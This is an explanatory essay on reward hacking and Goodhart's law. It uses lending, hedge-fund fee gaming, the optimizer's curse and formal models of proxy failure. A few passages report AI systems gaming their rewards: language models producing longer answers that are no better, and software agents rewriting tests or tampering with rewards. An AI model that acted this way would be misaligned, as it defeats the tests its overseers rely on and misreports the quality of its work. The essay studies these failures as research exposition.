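# Proxy rewards that favour risky outputs, and why models of past behaviour may not contain them

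## What does it mean to reward a risky output?

A proxy reward is a measurable score that designers train an automated system to raise, in place of something they want but cannot measure directly. Lenders, social media companies, advertisers and AI developers all rely on such scores. Raising the score can also cause harm, and the problem is worst when the score rises at once but the harm is rare, appears years later or falls on third parties. Economists encountered one form of this problem in the 1970s, when central banks tried to control inflation through the money supply. Machine learning researchers now study it as reward hacking.

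Suppose a mortgage lender builds a program that approves or refuses applications. The lender earns a fee on every loan and sells the loan to investors within a few weeks, so it gives the program one point for each approval. Some borrowers will stop paying, most of them three or four years later, and the investors will bear the loss.

Borrowers and investors want loans that people can repay, and the company's owners would probably say they do too. That is the *true objective*, but nobody can tell on the day of approval whether a loan meets it. The number of approvals is the *proxy reward*. The program's *policy* is the rule it uses to approve or reject applications. In current systems the policy is often a trained neural network, and it may give probabilities instead of fixed answers. Optimising the policy means searching for versions with a higher proxy reward, though the search need not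 find the best one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for any process that tends to move towards such policies.

Now compare two policies, with made-up figures. A strict one approves 100 loans, of which 2 default. A loose one approves 200, of which 30 default. Let each repaid loan be worth 1 unit to everyone concerned and let each default cost 10. The strict policy is then worth 98 − 20 = 78 and the loose one 170 − 300 = −130, yet the loose one earns twice the proxy reward. *Reward misspecification* is a difference of this kind, one that changes which behaviour scores best. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there is at least one pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

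$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the total reward that a policy collects on average.

An incomplete score does not have to mislead. In their example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values the three rooms equally. A reward for the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but never ranks two cleaning plans the wrong way round. A reward for the attic alone can, because it puts cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Whether a score misleads depends on how much the omitted items together weigh against the ones it counts. In the lending case, the omitted item is the default, which outweighs the fee many times over.

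*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true objective or fails to advance it. The lending program does this when the search moves it from the strict policy to the loose one. The program needs no motive or trick to do so, because the search compares only the number of approvals.

As a safeguard, the company might fit a default model, which estimates each applicant's chance of default, to ten years of its own past loans. The program would then refuse anyone whose estimate exceeds 5%. But the loan officers who made those loans checked payslips and turned away most people who had none. The program can add approvals fastest among applicants without payslips, and the old records contain almost no examples of them. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model was fitted to and those it is used in. For these new applicants, an estimate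 of 4% is an extrapolation that the company can't confirm from its records.

The search itself causes this shift, and bad luck has little to do with it. If the default model mistakenly rates some group as safe, a search for approvals will tend to find that group because it offers extra approvals. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the same shift in language model training. Early on, a high proxy reward goes along with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score.

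### Two senses of "risky"

The word "risky" has two meanings here. An asset is risky when its possible returns vary widely. The case of interest is an asset that pays a little most of the time but very rarely loses a great deal. The chance of that large loss is called tail risk. A message, an advert or an action is risky when it carries a serious chance of harming someone. For example, an advert could lead a pensioner to a fraudulent investment, or a software agent's command could delete a customer's files.

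These two senses of "risky" differ in ways that matter for remedies. An investor who knows about tail risk can demand a higher return for bearing it, and many sensibly do. The pensioner had no part in the sale of the advert and could not have asked for a better price. Investment losses also eventually appear in somebody's accounts, whereas a platform may never record the harm from a message. A single mortgage can be risky in both senses, to the investor who bought it and to the family that may lose the house.

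In both cases, the proxy rewards the output immediately, at the approval or the click, but leaves out the harm because it is rare, comes late or falls on other people. Any one of these reasons may be enough. If a loan went bad within a week on the lender's own books, it would lower the company's profit in time for somebody to change the policy.

Skalse and colleagues list algorithmic trading and content recommendation among the settings where an unintended outcome could be catastrophic. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a reason to treat the two together, which is that both systems can alter the conditions under which their designers tested them. A large trade moves the market, and a recommendation can change the user's tastes.

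### Goodhart's law

The general observation behind this is older than machine learning. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Economists can count money in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure, or "aggregate", that had shown the most stable relationship with national income and hence with prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that governments had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

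In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the sentence a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, and he acknowledges that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of the period would have disturbed the figures anyway. Even so, the British failure was large. In *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, Needham (2011) finds that the Bank's equations for money demand were "spectacularly wrong" in 1972, and that a banking crisis followed.

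Goodhart's much later paper, *Competition and Credit Control* (2014), shows how such a failure could happen. British banks had to hold a certain proportion of liquid assets (assets they could quickly turn into cash), and officials hoped to restrain lending by keeping those assets scarce. But commercial bills, a form of short-term business debt, also counted as liquid. A bank could therefore create the liquid assets it needed by adjusting its interest rates so that customers borrowed through bills instead of ordinary advances. The paper adds that a bankers' cartel had fixed the relevant rates relative to each other for decades, so nobody had any experience of what would happen when the rates moved relative to each other. The default model in the lending example has the same gap in its records.

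The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is broader than Goodhart's original remark, and perhaps too broad. The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that a thermostat measures and targets a room's temperature without spoiling it as a measure, and that the number of infections remained a good guide for anyone trying to eliminate smallpox. On this reading, Goodhart's remark concerns proxies for the hidden state of a complicated system, and the lesson is to target the thing one cares about. That seems right, but it is less help to the lender, who has to decide today and will learn about repayment over the next thirty years.

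### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation, and distinguishes four variants. All four can be seen in the lending example if the company runs its program in a hundred towns and compares them by monthly approvals.

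*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. The town with the most approvals probably has many creditworthy residents, but it probably also had a lucky month. In the simplest model the measure is the goal plus a random error, $M = G + \text{noise}$, so selecting for a high $M$ also selects for a high error. If luck accounts for half of the variance in approvals and both parts follow normal distributions, a town with 40 more approvals than average owes, on average, about 20 of them to luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule supplies the correction, while Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no one can avoid it. Both can be right, because the correction improves the forecast without identifying which towns were lucky.

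In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the measure beyond the range where anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. Among towns with 50 to 150 approvals a month, more approvals may well have meant more sound loans. At 1,000 a month, the town has run out of people who can repay. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. An analyst may have fitted too simple a curve, such as a straight line, because the bend was too slight to notice in the available data. Or the relationship may change beyond some threshold, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Because the change can be sharp, *Embedded Agency* rates this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind. It also most closely resembles the problem with the default model.

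*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts to raise the measure and the goal does not improve with it. Suppose a new factory raises wages in a town, which leads to both more applications and more reliable repayment. The company sees applications and repayment rise together, so it buys advertising in other towns. Applications rise there, but wages and repayment do not. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a model that scores answers may use length as a sign of quality. Optimising against that model then produces longer answers that are no better.

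*Adversarial* Goodhart needs a second party with its own aims. For example, brokers who earn a commission on each approval help applicants overstate their incomes. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version that involves a payment a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In machine learning, the second party can be the policy under training. The 2022 work on reward models states that its experiments were not expected to capture this, because the models of the time were too weak for adversarial strategies, and that its results might break down once models grew stronger. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed rewriting tests and tampering with the reward among the typical patterns in software agents.

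*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the classification's adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and questions whether the original law covered the regressional one. The second criticism has some force, though Goodhart's own evidence may contain a regressional element. Central banks picked the aggregate with the most stable record out of several, and the best record in a group is usually partly due to chance. The chosen aggregate would therefore probably have been less stable afterwards even if no bank had changed its behaviour. The variants also tend to occur together. For example, when brokers inflate incomes (adversarial), lending moves into a range that the records never covered (extremal).

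### The two claims at issue

The lending example suggests that optimising a proxy that leaves out rare, late or external costs will increase the production of risky outputs. For this to happen, risky outputs must also score higher than safe ones or be easier to produce in quantity. The lender meets the second condition, because a doubtful applicant counts for as much as a sound one and the sound ones run out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that whether more optimisation is useless or harmful depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values.

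A separate claim is that safeguards learned from past behaviour may not prevent the increase. These safeguards include loan-default models, content filters trained on old posts, and penalties that keep a new policy close to an earlier one. They can fail because the past contains no examples of what the optimiser now produces, or because people behaved differently when nobody paid them for the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the related argument that tests on fixed datasets are insufficient because they cannot measure how a system changes its surroundings after release. Their support includes a simulation of one user and one recommender, which they describe as very simplified, so it shows that the effect is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. The claim about safeguards would be wrong for one that refused everything unfamiliar, or one whose records already included a similar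 episode. Mortgage lending is a historical case where both exceptions can be looked for.

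## Why does a reward that ignores rare losses select for risk?

The lending program turns to doubtful applicants once it runs out of sound ones, but a reward can favour risk even when safe options are plentiful. If the recipient of the reward shares in gains but not losses, a wider spread of results brings a higher reward on average. If a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, the winner tends to come from the group with the noisiest scores, even when that group is worse. Economists have studied the effect of one-sided pay most closely in fund management, and have explained why several obvious fixes there fall short.

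### Sharing the gains but not the losses

Suppose a manager runs a fund of 100, keeps 20% of any gain and pays nothing towards a loss. If the fund is equally likely to gain or lose 10 each year, its average profit is zero, but the manager earns 2 half of the time and so averages 1 a year. If the swings grow to 30, the fund's average profit is still zero, but the manager averages 3. The manager receives $0.2 \times \max(R, 0)$, where $R$ is the fund's profit. This function is convex because it is flat over losses and rises over gains, so spreading $R$ out around the same mean can raise the manager's average pay but never lower it.

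Swings of 30 would show up in the accounts, and investors might leave. A manager can get the same advantage with a much smoother record by selling what amounts to disaster insurance. Suppose a fund with 100 sells bets on an event that has a 10% chance of happening each year. Each bet pays out 1 if the event happens and sells at the fair price of 0.1. The fund keeps enough money to pay every bet in full, so the number of bets $c$ must satisfy $c = 100 + 0.1c$, which gives 111.1. If the event doesn't happen, the bets expire and the fund has gained 11.1%. If it does, the fund pays out everything it has. The average value at the end of the year is 0.9 × 111.1 = 100, so the expected profit is zero. The manager's fee is 2.2 in a good year and 2.0 on average, and all of it comes from the investors, who expect to end the year with 98. The fund still has a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of going five years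 without a loss.

The same calculation works for any payout probability $p$. The gain in a good year is $p/(1-p)$ and the average fee on a fund of 100 is $20p$, so the average fee rises in proportion to the chance of ruin.

| Chance of ruin each year | Gain in a good year | Average fee in the first year | Chance of five clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.2 | 95% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 2.0 | 59% |
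| 20% | 25.0% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 50% | 100.0% | 10.0 | 3% |

A manager who cared only about the average fee would choose the bottom row, but one who also wanted to stay in business and attract new investors would choose a row nearer the top, where the risk is harder to see.

The example simplifies one from *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007). Hedge funds are largely unregulated investment funds that often keep their trades secret. They typically charge 2% of assets each year plus 20% of gains above a benchmark ("two and twenty"). In the paper, a man named Oz starts with $100 million, holds it in Treasury bills at 4% and sells bets on an event with a 10% chance of happening. He expects to earn over $19 million in fees in the first five years. Foster and Young doubt that real managers do anything so transparent, but they think more sophisticated versions are probably in use. They cite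 earlier research finding that the returns of many share-trading hedge funds resemble those from selling insurance against a market fall, though they add that this does not prove managers do it deliberately.

One-sided fees cost investors money even if no fund manager gambles. CAIA, a professional association for alternative investments, quotes an estimate that hedge funds lost $147.1 billion before fees in 2008. Investors still paid $4.4 billion in incentive fees that year, by the same estimate, because profitable funds charged for their gains while the others refunded nothing for their losses.

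### How an unskilled manager copies a skilled one

Investors might hope that a long record would sort good managers from lucky ones. Foster and Young prove a theorem that limits this hope severely. Let $x_t$ be the factor by which a fund beats its benchmark in year $t$, so that 1.10 means a return 10% above it. A manager is unskilled if no strategy available to them beats the benchmark on average. The theorem states that for any series of good years, with every $x_t$ at least 1, an unskilled manager can produce exactly that series with probability at least

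$$\frac{1}{x_1 \times x_2 \times \cdots \times x_T}.$$

The proof uses the same trade as the example. To inflate one year's return by a factor $x$, the mimic sells options priced at $1 - 1/x$ per unit of possible payout and backs them with the whole fund. If the options expire worthless, the fund's holdings have grown by the factor $x$. If they pay out, the fund loses everything. The mimic chooses options whose chance of paying out is no greater than their price, so the fund survives the year with probability at least $1/x$. If the mimic repeats the trade, these probabilities multiply. The mimic needs to know what returns the skilled manager reports, but not how they were earned.

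A manager who fakes an extra 3% a year has a 74% chance of lasting ten years, and one who fakes an extra 10% has a 39% chance. More frequent reporting doesn't lower these odds, because they depend on the total compounded return, not the number of reports. Foster and Young calculate that on a $100 million fund that claims to beat a 5% safe return by 10% a year for a decade, a truly skilled manager earns over $80 million in fees, and one who fakes the returns can expect somewhat more than $40 million.

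The bound also shows how long a convincing record would have to be. If investors can look only at returns and want to accept an unskilled manager at most one time in twenty, they must reject any steady record whose compounded advantage is below a factor of 20, since a mimic could reach it more than 5% of the time. An advantage of 10% a year takes about 31 years to compound to that factor, and 3% a year takes about a century. Ordinary statistical tests need much less time, but they assume that a fund's excess returns are independent and normally distributed. Foster, Stine and Young (2011) point out in *A Markov Test for Alpha* that this assumption often fails. In *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns*, Young and Foster propose a test that managers cannot game by trading options, and they describe it as conservative.

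This can happen even when the manager is honest. Foster and Young distinguish con artists, who know that their returns are fake, from managers who sincerely but wrongly believe they have talent. Both want to maximise their fees, and the fee structure rewards both for exposing investors to large, unlikely losses.

### Deferred bonuses, clawbacks and penalties

The usual proposed reforms are meant to make the manager bear some of the later loss. One common clause, the high-water mark, allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. It has no effect on the mimic, whose fund reaches a new peak every year until the year it collapses.

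*Deferral* means paying the bonus only after several years. In the fund of 100, a manager who takes a fee every year and leaves the rest invested expects to collect 9.6 over five years. If the contract instead pays 20% of the total gain at the end, the manager receives 13.9 with probability 59% and nothing otherwise, or 8.2 on average. Deferral therefore reduces the manager's expected income by only about a seventh. Each extra year makes the fund more likely to collapse before the bonus is paid, but it also makes the bonus larger if the fund survives, and these two effects largely cancel.

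Foster and Young consider a $100 million fund that runs for ten years with a faked advantage of 10%. The fund has a 38.6% chance of surviving, in which case it grows to $352 million. Their 2008 draft gives the expected value of the final bonus as $43.3 million, but the manager receives that amount only if the fund survives, so the expected value is about $16.7 million. On the same assumptions, the 2% annual charge adds roughly $24 million in expectation. The correction weakens the example, but a manager with no skill can still expect to earn about $40 million.

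A *clawback* lets investors recover past bonuses after a loss. If the manager of the fund of 100 had to return all earlier fees whenever the fund collapsed within the five years, the manager's expected income would fall from 9.6 to 7.8. It stays well above zero because in 59% of cases the fund does not collapse within that period, and the manager keeps the fees even though the investors carried the risk throughout.

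Requiring the manager to invest in the fund may not deter a mimic. The mimic's bets are fairly priced, so they cost the manager's own stake nothing on average, and the manager still earns the fees. The manager may also be able to offset the exposure with private trades. *Profit Sharing In Hedge Funds* (He and Kou, 2018) studies a stronger arrangement, in which the manager's stake covers any losses before the investors' money does. In its model, with reasonable parameters, switching to this arrangement can reduce the fund's risk and leave both the manager and the investors better off. That is encouraging for moderate losses, but the arrangement adds little deterrent against a bet that empties the fund, because the manager's stake is lost in either case.

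Outright penalties come closest to working. Suppose a manager must deposit $20 million in escrow and forfeits it if the fund collapses. Take the same ten years at 10% above the benchmark, which multiplies money by 2.59 relative to the benchmark. A mimic would collect the total fee $F$ with probability 38.6% and lose the deposit with probability 61.4%, so the job is worth taking only if

$$0.386F > 0.614 \times 20, \quad\text{or}\quad F > 31.9 \text{ million}.$$

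A skilled manager runs no risk of forfeiting the deposit but has to leave it idle for ten years. If she could invest it herself, it would earn an extra 1.59 × 20 = $31.9 million, so she too needs a fee above $31.9 million. The two thresholds are equal for any size of deposit and any series of returns, so a penalty large enough to keep out the mimics also keeps out skilled managers.

This proof assumes that managers care only about their average income. Many people would turn down a 61% chance of losing $20 million at any plausible fee, which should make penalties work better in practice than in the proof. Foster and Young reply that a cautious manager can run several funds under separate names with independent bets, so that the manager's total income is close to the average. That would work if the manager could hide the connection between the funds and find bets that don't fail together.

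*Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), the published version of the argument, concludes that no pay scheme based on past returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Deferring pay or clawing it back does not change this unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategy. However, separating managers is harder than improving their behaviour, and the March 2008 draft treats the two as different problems. It accepts that deferral, stakes and penalties partly align a manager's interests with those of investors.

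### Payment dates that depend on performance

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, model a manager who can secretly make any fairly priced trade, not only bets on rare disasters. Investors judge the manager's skill from past returns and move their money accordingly. In a simplified version where the manager cares about this period's return and the reputation it creates, the best way to cheat is to take hidden tail risk. The manager sells disaster insurance and adds some random variation to the income so that investors can't work out what the trade was.

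The temptation to gamble is strongest when the manager is impatient, when a skilled manager could earn a high return for each unit of risk, and when a larger fund would not dilute that return much. The last two conditions matter because they make a good reputation valuable. Investors then read more into each year's result and bring more money after a good one. The model predicts that "fallen stars", managers who began well and then disappointed, are especially likely to gamble. In the model, a high-water mark can work if investors neither add nor withdraw money in response to results, but it generally fails when they do, as real investors do.

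Makarov and Plantin then construct a contract that removes the incentive to gamble entirely within the model. It defers the manager's pay to a date that depends on the fund's cumulative performance, and adjusts the promised amount so that the manager never does better by leaving. The contract relies on the fact that a gamble can improve a manager's reputation for a while, but true skill eventually shows. Makarov and Plantin see the contract as a theoretical basis for the deferral and clawback rules that regulators and banks proposed after the 2008 crisis, provided that those rules tie payment to performance in this way.

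This contradicts Foster and Young less than it seems to, because they consider what investors can learn from a record of fixed length, whereas Makarov and Plantin let the wait grow as long as necessary. The wait needed depends on how much the mimic fakes. By Foster and Young's figures, a mimic who fakes 10% a year has a 15% chance of lasting twenty years, but one who fakes 1% has an 82% chance. Movable dates should therefore deter bold gambling better than timid gambling, which could last a whole career, though it also earns much less.

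Ma, Tang and Gómez (2016), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance*, find that mutual fund managers with explicit performance pay later outperformed others, particularly when their pay depended on results over a longer period. This may be because better managers prefer such contracts. Mutual funds also publish their holdings and face limits on borrowing, so they have some of the transparency that Foster and Young consider necessary.

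### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

A reward that counted losses in full would remove the one-sided payoff, but not an effect that comes from selection alone. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest is probably an overestimate, so the chosen option tends to disappoint.

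If three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Someone who picks the option with that estimate will therefore be disappointed by 0.85 on average. When the true values are further apart, the best option is picked more often and the average disappointment shrinks, but slowly. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction because a simulation error had understated the disappointment. With true values one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 reported in the original paper.

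This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law in a different setting. If every option's estimate has the same amount of error, the curse makes the forecast for the chosen option too high, but the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. When some estimates are noisier than others, picking the highest one can lead to the wrong choice.

Suppose a company scores 100 safe candidates and 100 risky ones, which could be loans, trading rules or adverts. Each safe candidate is worth 0 and each risky one −2. The scores are correct on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 for the safe group and 3 for the risky group. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.5, so the top safe score is about 2.5 and the top risky score is about −2 + 3 × 2.5 = 5.5. If the company picks the candidate with the highest score, it will choose a risky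 one more than 99 times in 100, and will expect about 5.5 from something worth −2.

Which kind of candidate wins depends on how many the company compares. With one of each kind, the safe one wins about 74% of the time. With four of each, the expected top scores are about level. In general, the expected top score from a group of $n$ candidates with average value $\mu$ and error $\sigma$ is roughly $\mu + \sigma k_n$, where $k_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. Since $k_n$ grows slowly but without limit as $n$ increases, the noisier group will have the higher expected top score in a large enough search, however much lower its average value is.

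Risky candidates are likely to have noisier scores. Results that vary widely are harder to judge from a short trial, and an evaluator makes larger errors about a group when it has seen few examples of it. In the lending example, applicants without payslips have widely varying results, and the evaluator has seen few of them.

The example assumes that the whole spread in the risky scores is error. If enough of it reflects real differences in value, searching among risky candidates can be worthwhile, which is how venture capital is supposed to work. If the scores stay the same but a share $s$ of their variance comes from real differences, the winning risky candidate is worth about $-2 + 7.5s$ on average. That is more than a safe candidate is worth once $s$ exceeds roughly 27%.

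Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction called ["disciplined skepticism"]. It pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulls harder where the error is larger. With the 200 candidates, the correction would return every risky score to −2, and the company would choose a safe candidate. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, recounts that its author and a colleague published much the same method a year after Smith and Winkler, without using the name. The correction is sound, but it needs a fair estimate of how noisy each group's scores are. If the company wrongly applies the same correction to all 200 candidates, their ranking can stay the same.

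### From fund managers to trained systems

Selecting policies by their past returns has the same effect as a con artist's motive, even though a trained policy has no intentions towards its investors. If a developer compares trading policies by their five-year records and keeps the best, about 59 of every 100 policies that sell insurance against a disaster with a 10% chance each year will have no losses in that time. Each of these will show a gain of 11.1% a year and rank above a policy that really earns 5%. A policy trained to maximise average reward also fits Foster and Young's assumption of indifference to risk better than people do, because it has no savings or reputation of its own to protect. Experiments are needed to show whether AI trading agents actually take hidden tail risk.

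The result about penalties does not apply to training a policy, because it depends on skilled managers being free to turn down a harsh contract, and a policy has no such choice. A developer can therefore make the penalty as large as the harm. In the lending example, subtracting 10 points for each default would make the strict policy score higher than the loose one again.

However, the penalty only has an effect if a loss occurs during training. If a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in each training run-through, then 1,000 run-throughs will contain no disaster about 90% of the time, and in those cases the size of the penalty makes no difference. Deferral has a similar problem, because a lender that waits for defaults will wait three or four years for most of them, and by then it may have retrained the program many times on approvals alone.

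Unlike hedge fund investors, developers can read the log of everything the policy did, so they could calculate what a trading policy would lose in a crash without waiting for one. This is close to the transparency that Foster and Young recommend, but it works only for dangers that somebody has thought to test for.

The mimicry theorem also assumes that, as in financial markets, somebody is always willing to buy insurance against a rare event, in large amounts and at a fair price. A company that ranks posts or adverts has no such market, so nothing guarantees that it can raise its score by taking risks. It can do so only if some of the posts or adverts offer a risky way to score well, as fraudulent adverts do when they earn money. The optimiser's curse requires only a large search and scores that are noisier for some candidates than for others, so it can arise without a market or one-sided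 pay. The calculation above used normally distributed errors, and heavy-tailed errors would make the top scores even more misleading.

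## When does pushing harder on an imperfect measure start to do damage?

Almost any proxy reward can lead a search to policies that are worse by the true objective. Whether the search finds them depends on how the proxy's errors behave at the extremes and how widely the search can range. Simple mathematical models cover both factors. Experiments on language models have shown the true objective rising and then falling as the proxy is optimised harder, though they used a simulated stand-in for human judgement.

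### Almost every proxy can mislead

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards *unhackable* if they never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, although one reward may rank two policies equally when the other does not. A proxy passes this test trivially if it gives every policy the same total reward or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other proxy passes once the set of policies includes all stochastic policies, which choose actions according to probabilities.

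In the cleaning robot example, the proxy reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe for fixed cleaning plans, but not for plans that involve chance. Suppose a robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half of the time. It averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true reward is lower.

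The simplest version of the proof also uses chance. It mixes a policy that is best by both rewards with one that is worst by both, using a weighted coin flip at the start to choose which to follow. With the right weight, this mixture can match any third policy's total on either reward. Suppose that matching it on the true reward takes a 60% chance of the best policy, but matching it on the proxy takes 80%. A mixture with a 70% chance of the best policy then scores higher than the third policy on the true reward but lower on the proxy. Such reversals are impossible only if the two weights are equal for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

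The same proof applies when the search is limited to policies that already score well on the proxy, so that restriction doesn't help. But Skalse and colleagues show that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike. A lender that lets its program choose among three written approval rules could therefore have such a proxy, though the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it without knowing the true reward.

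The definition is also very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy misranks only policies that no search would reach or that differ by a trivial amount. Skalse and colleagues accept that hackability by no means guarantees hacking.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

Optimising a proxy that counts only some of the features people value can drive the true reward arbitrarily low, according to Skalse and colleagues' summary of *Consequences of misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020). The result assumes that each further unit of a feature adds less value than the one before and requires a larger reduction in the others.

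Suppose the lender has 100 hours of staff time a week. It spends 20 on processing applications and 40 on checking incomes, and leaves 40 idle. The true value is the natural logarithm of the processing hours plus the natural logarithm of the checking hours, and the proxy counts only the first term.

| Hours processing | Hours checking | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
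| 60 | 40 | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The program first uses the idle hours, and both columns rise. After that, every extra hour of processing is taken from checking. The last few hours add almost nothing to the proxy, but the true value falls without limit. The damage depends on processing and checking competing for the same staff. If a computer checked incomes without using staff time, cutting the checks would not raise the proxy.

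### The goal plus an error

The search for a high score can also fail when nothing competes for resources, simply because the score contains mistakes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang start from the simple model behind regressional Goodhart, $M = G + \xi$, with an error $\xi$ that is independent of the goal $G$. If both are normally distributed around zero, the expected goal at a given score $m$ is

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(\xi)}\, m.$$

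When the true value and the error have equal variances, half of any rise in the measure is real, as it was for the lucky towns. More error makes the real share smaller but never negative, so pushing harder always helps a little.

Other errors behave differently. Suppose half of a very large pool of loans are good and worth 1, the other half are bad and worth 0, and the lender keeps only those whose score exceeds a threshold. The table shows the share of good loans among those the lender keeps. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors have a mean of 1, and the power-law errors exceed any value $x$ above 1 with probability $x^{-2.5}$.

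| Score threshold | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 85% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 64% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 57% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

To pass a threshold of 10, a bad loan needs an error of at least 10 and a good one needs an error of at least 9. Under the normal distribution, an error of at least 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one of at least 10, so nearly every loan that passes is good. Under the exponential, it is 2.7 times as likely, and this ratio is the same at every threshold. Under the power law, it is only 1.3 times as likely, and the ratio falls towards 1 as the threshold rises. Power-law errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, so a very high score mostly indicates a very large error.

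El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when the correlation between goal and measure among the top scorers falls to zero, making further optimisation useless, and *strong* when the correlation becomes negative, making further optimisation harmful. Exponential errors produce the weak form, and power-law errors produce the strong form. Normal errors produce a form they call very weak, because the correlation fades extremely slowly.

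*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies cases by what happens to the goal. The effect is benign if the goal still reaches its maximum while its correlation with the measure fades, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. By these definitions, the effect in the power-law column is weak, because the share of good loans falls only to 50%, the same as for a random pick.

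That floor holds for any independent error. A better candidate is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, so the candidates that pass are on average no worse than the pool. Independent errors can therefore erase all the gains from the search, but they cannot leave the lender worse off than if it had picked loans at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be when the goal is bounded and the errors are heavy-tailed. If the correlation between goal and measure is 0.99, they advise against selecting fewer than the top 14%. This looks too strict, because their derivation gives the goal a variance of 1, while a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. With the variance corrected, the expected goal peaks when about the top 4% are selected. If the errors are normal instead, their formula implies that a measure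 with the same correlation stays informative until selection reaches roughly one candidate in 50 billion.

### When the errors depend on the goal

The independence assumption is probably false in lending, because the applicants whose risk a default model predicts least accurately include many of the worst risks. The 200 candidates in the previous section followed the same pattern, and picking the one with the highest score did worse than picking at random, even though all the errors were normally distributed.

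El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the measure's error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, so a routine check of bias and spread would not reveal a problem. But the error has a thicker tail where the goal's value is lower. As selection on the measure tightens, the chosen candidates come increasingly from the worst outcomes, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

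Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption in two settings. If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the effect stays benign whatever the correlation between them. If the error varies more, the effect can be harmful. For example, when the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the same formula shows that the goal falls by 0.25 for every point gained on the measure. In that case, though, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated from the start, so anyone with a fair sample of past outcomes could see that the proxy was bad.

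Their other setting combines a goal that has an exponential distribution with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. Pushing the measure up drives the goal to its minimum of zero, and the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter if the density of large errors falls with the cube of their size, and to about an eighth if it falls with the fourth power. With a lighter tail, very large errors are so rare that they occur almost only where the goal is very small. The example shows that tail thickness alone doesn't determine the damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi chose this relationship for the purpose, so the example doesn't show how often real errors follow such a pattern.

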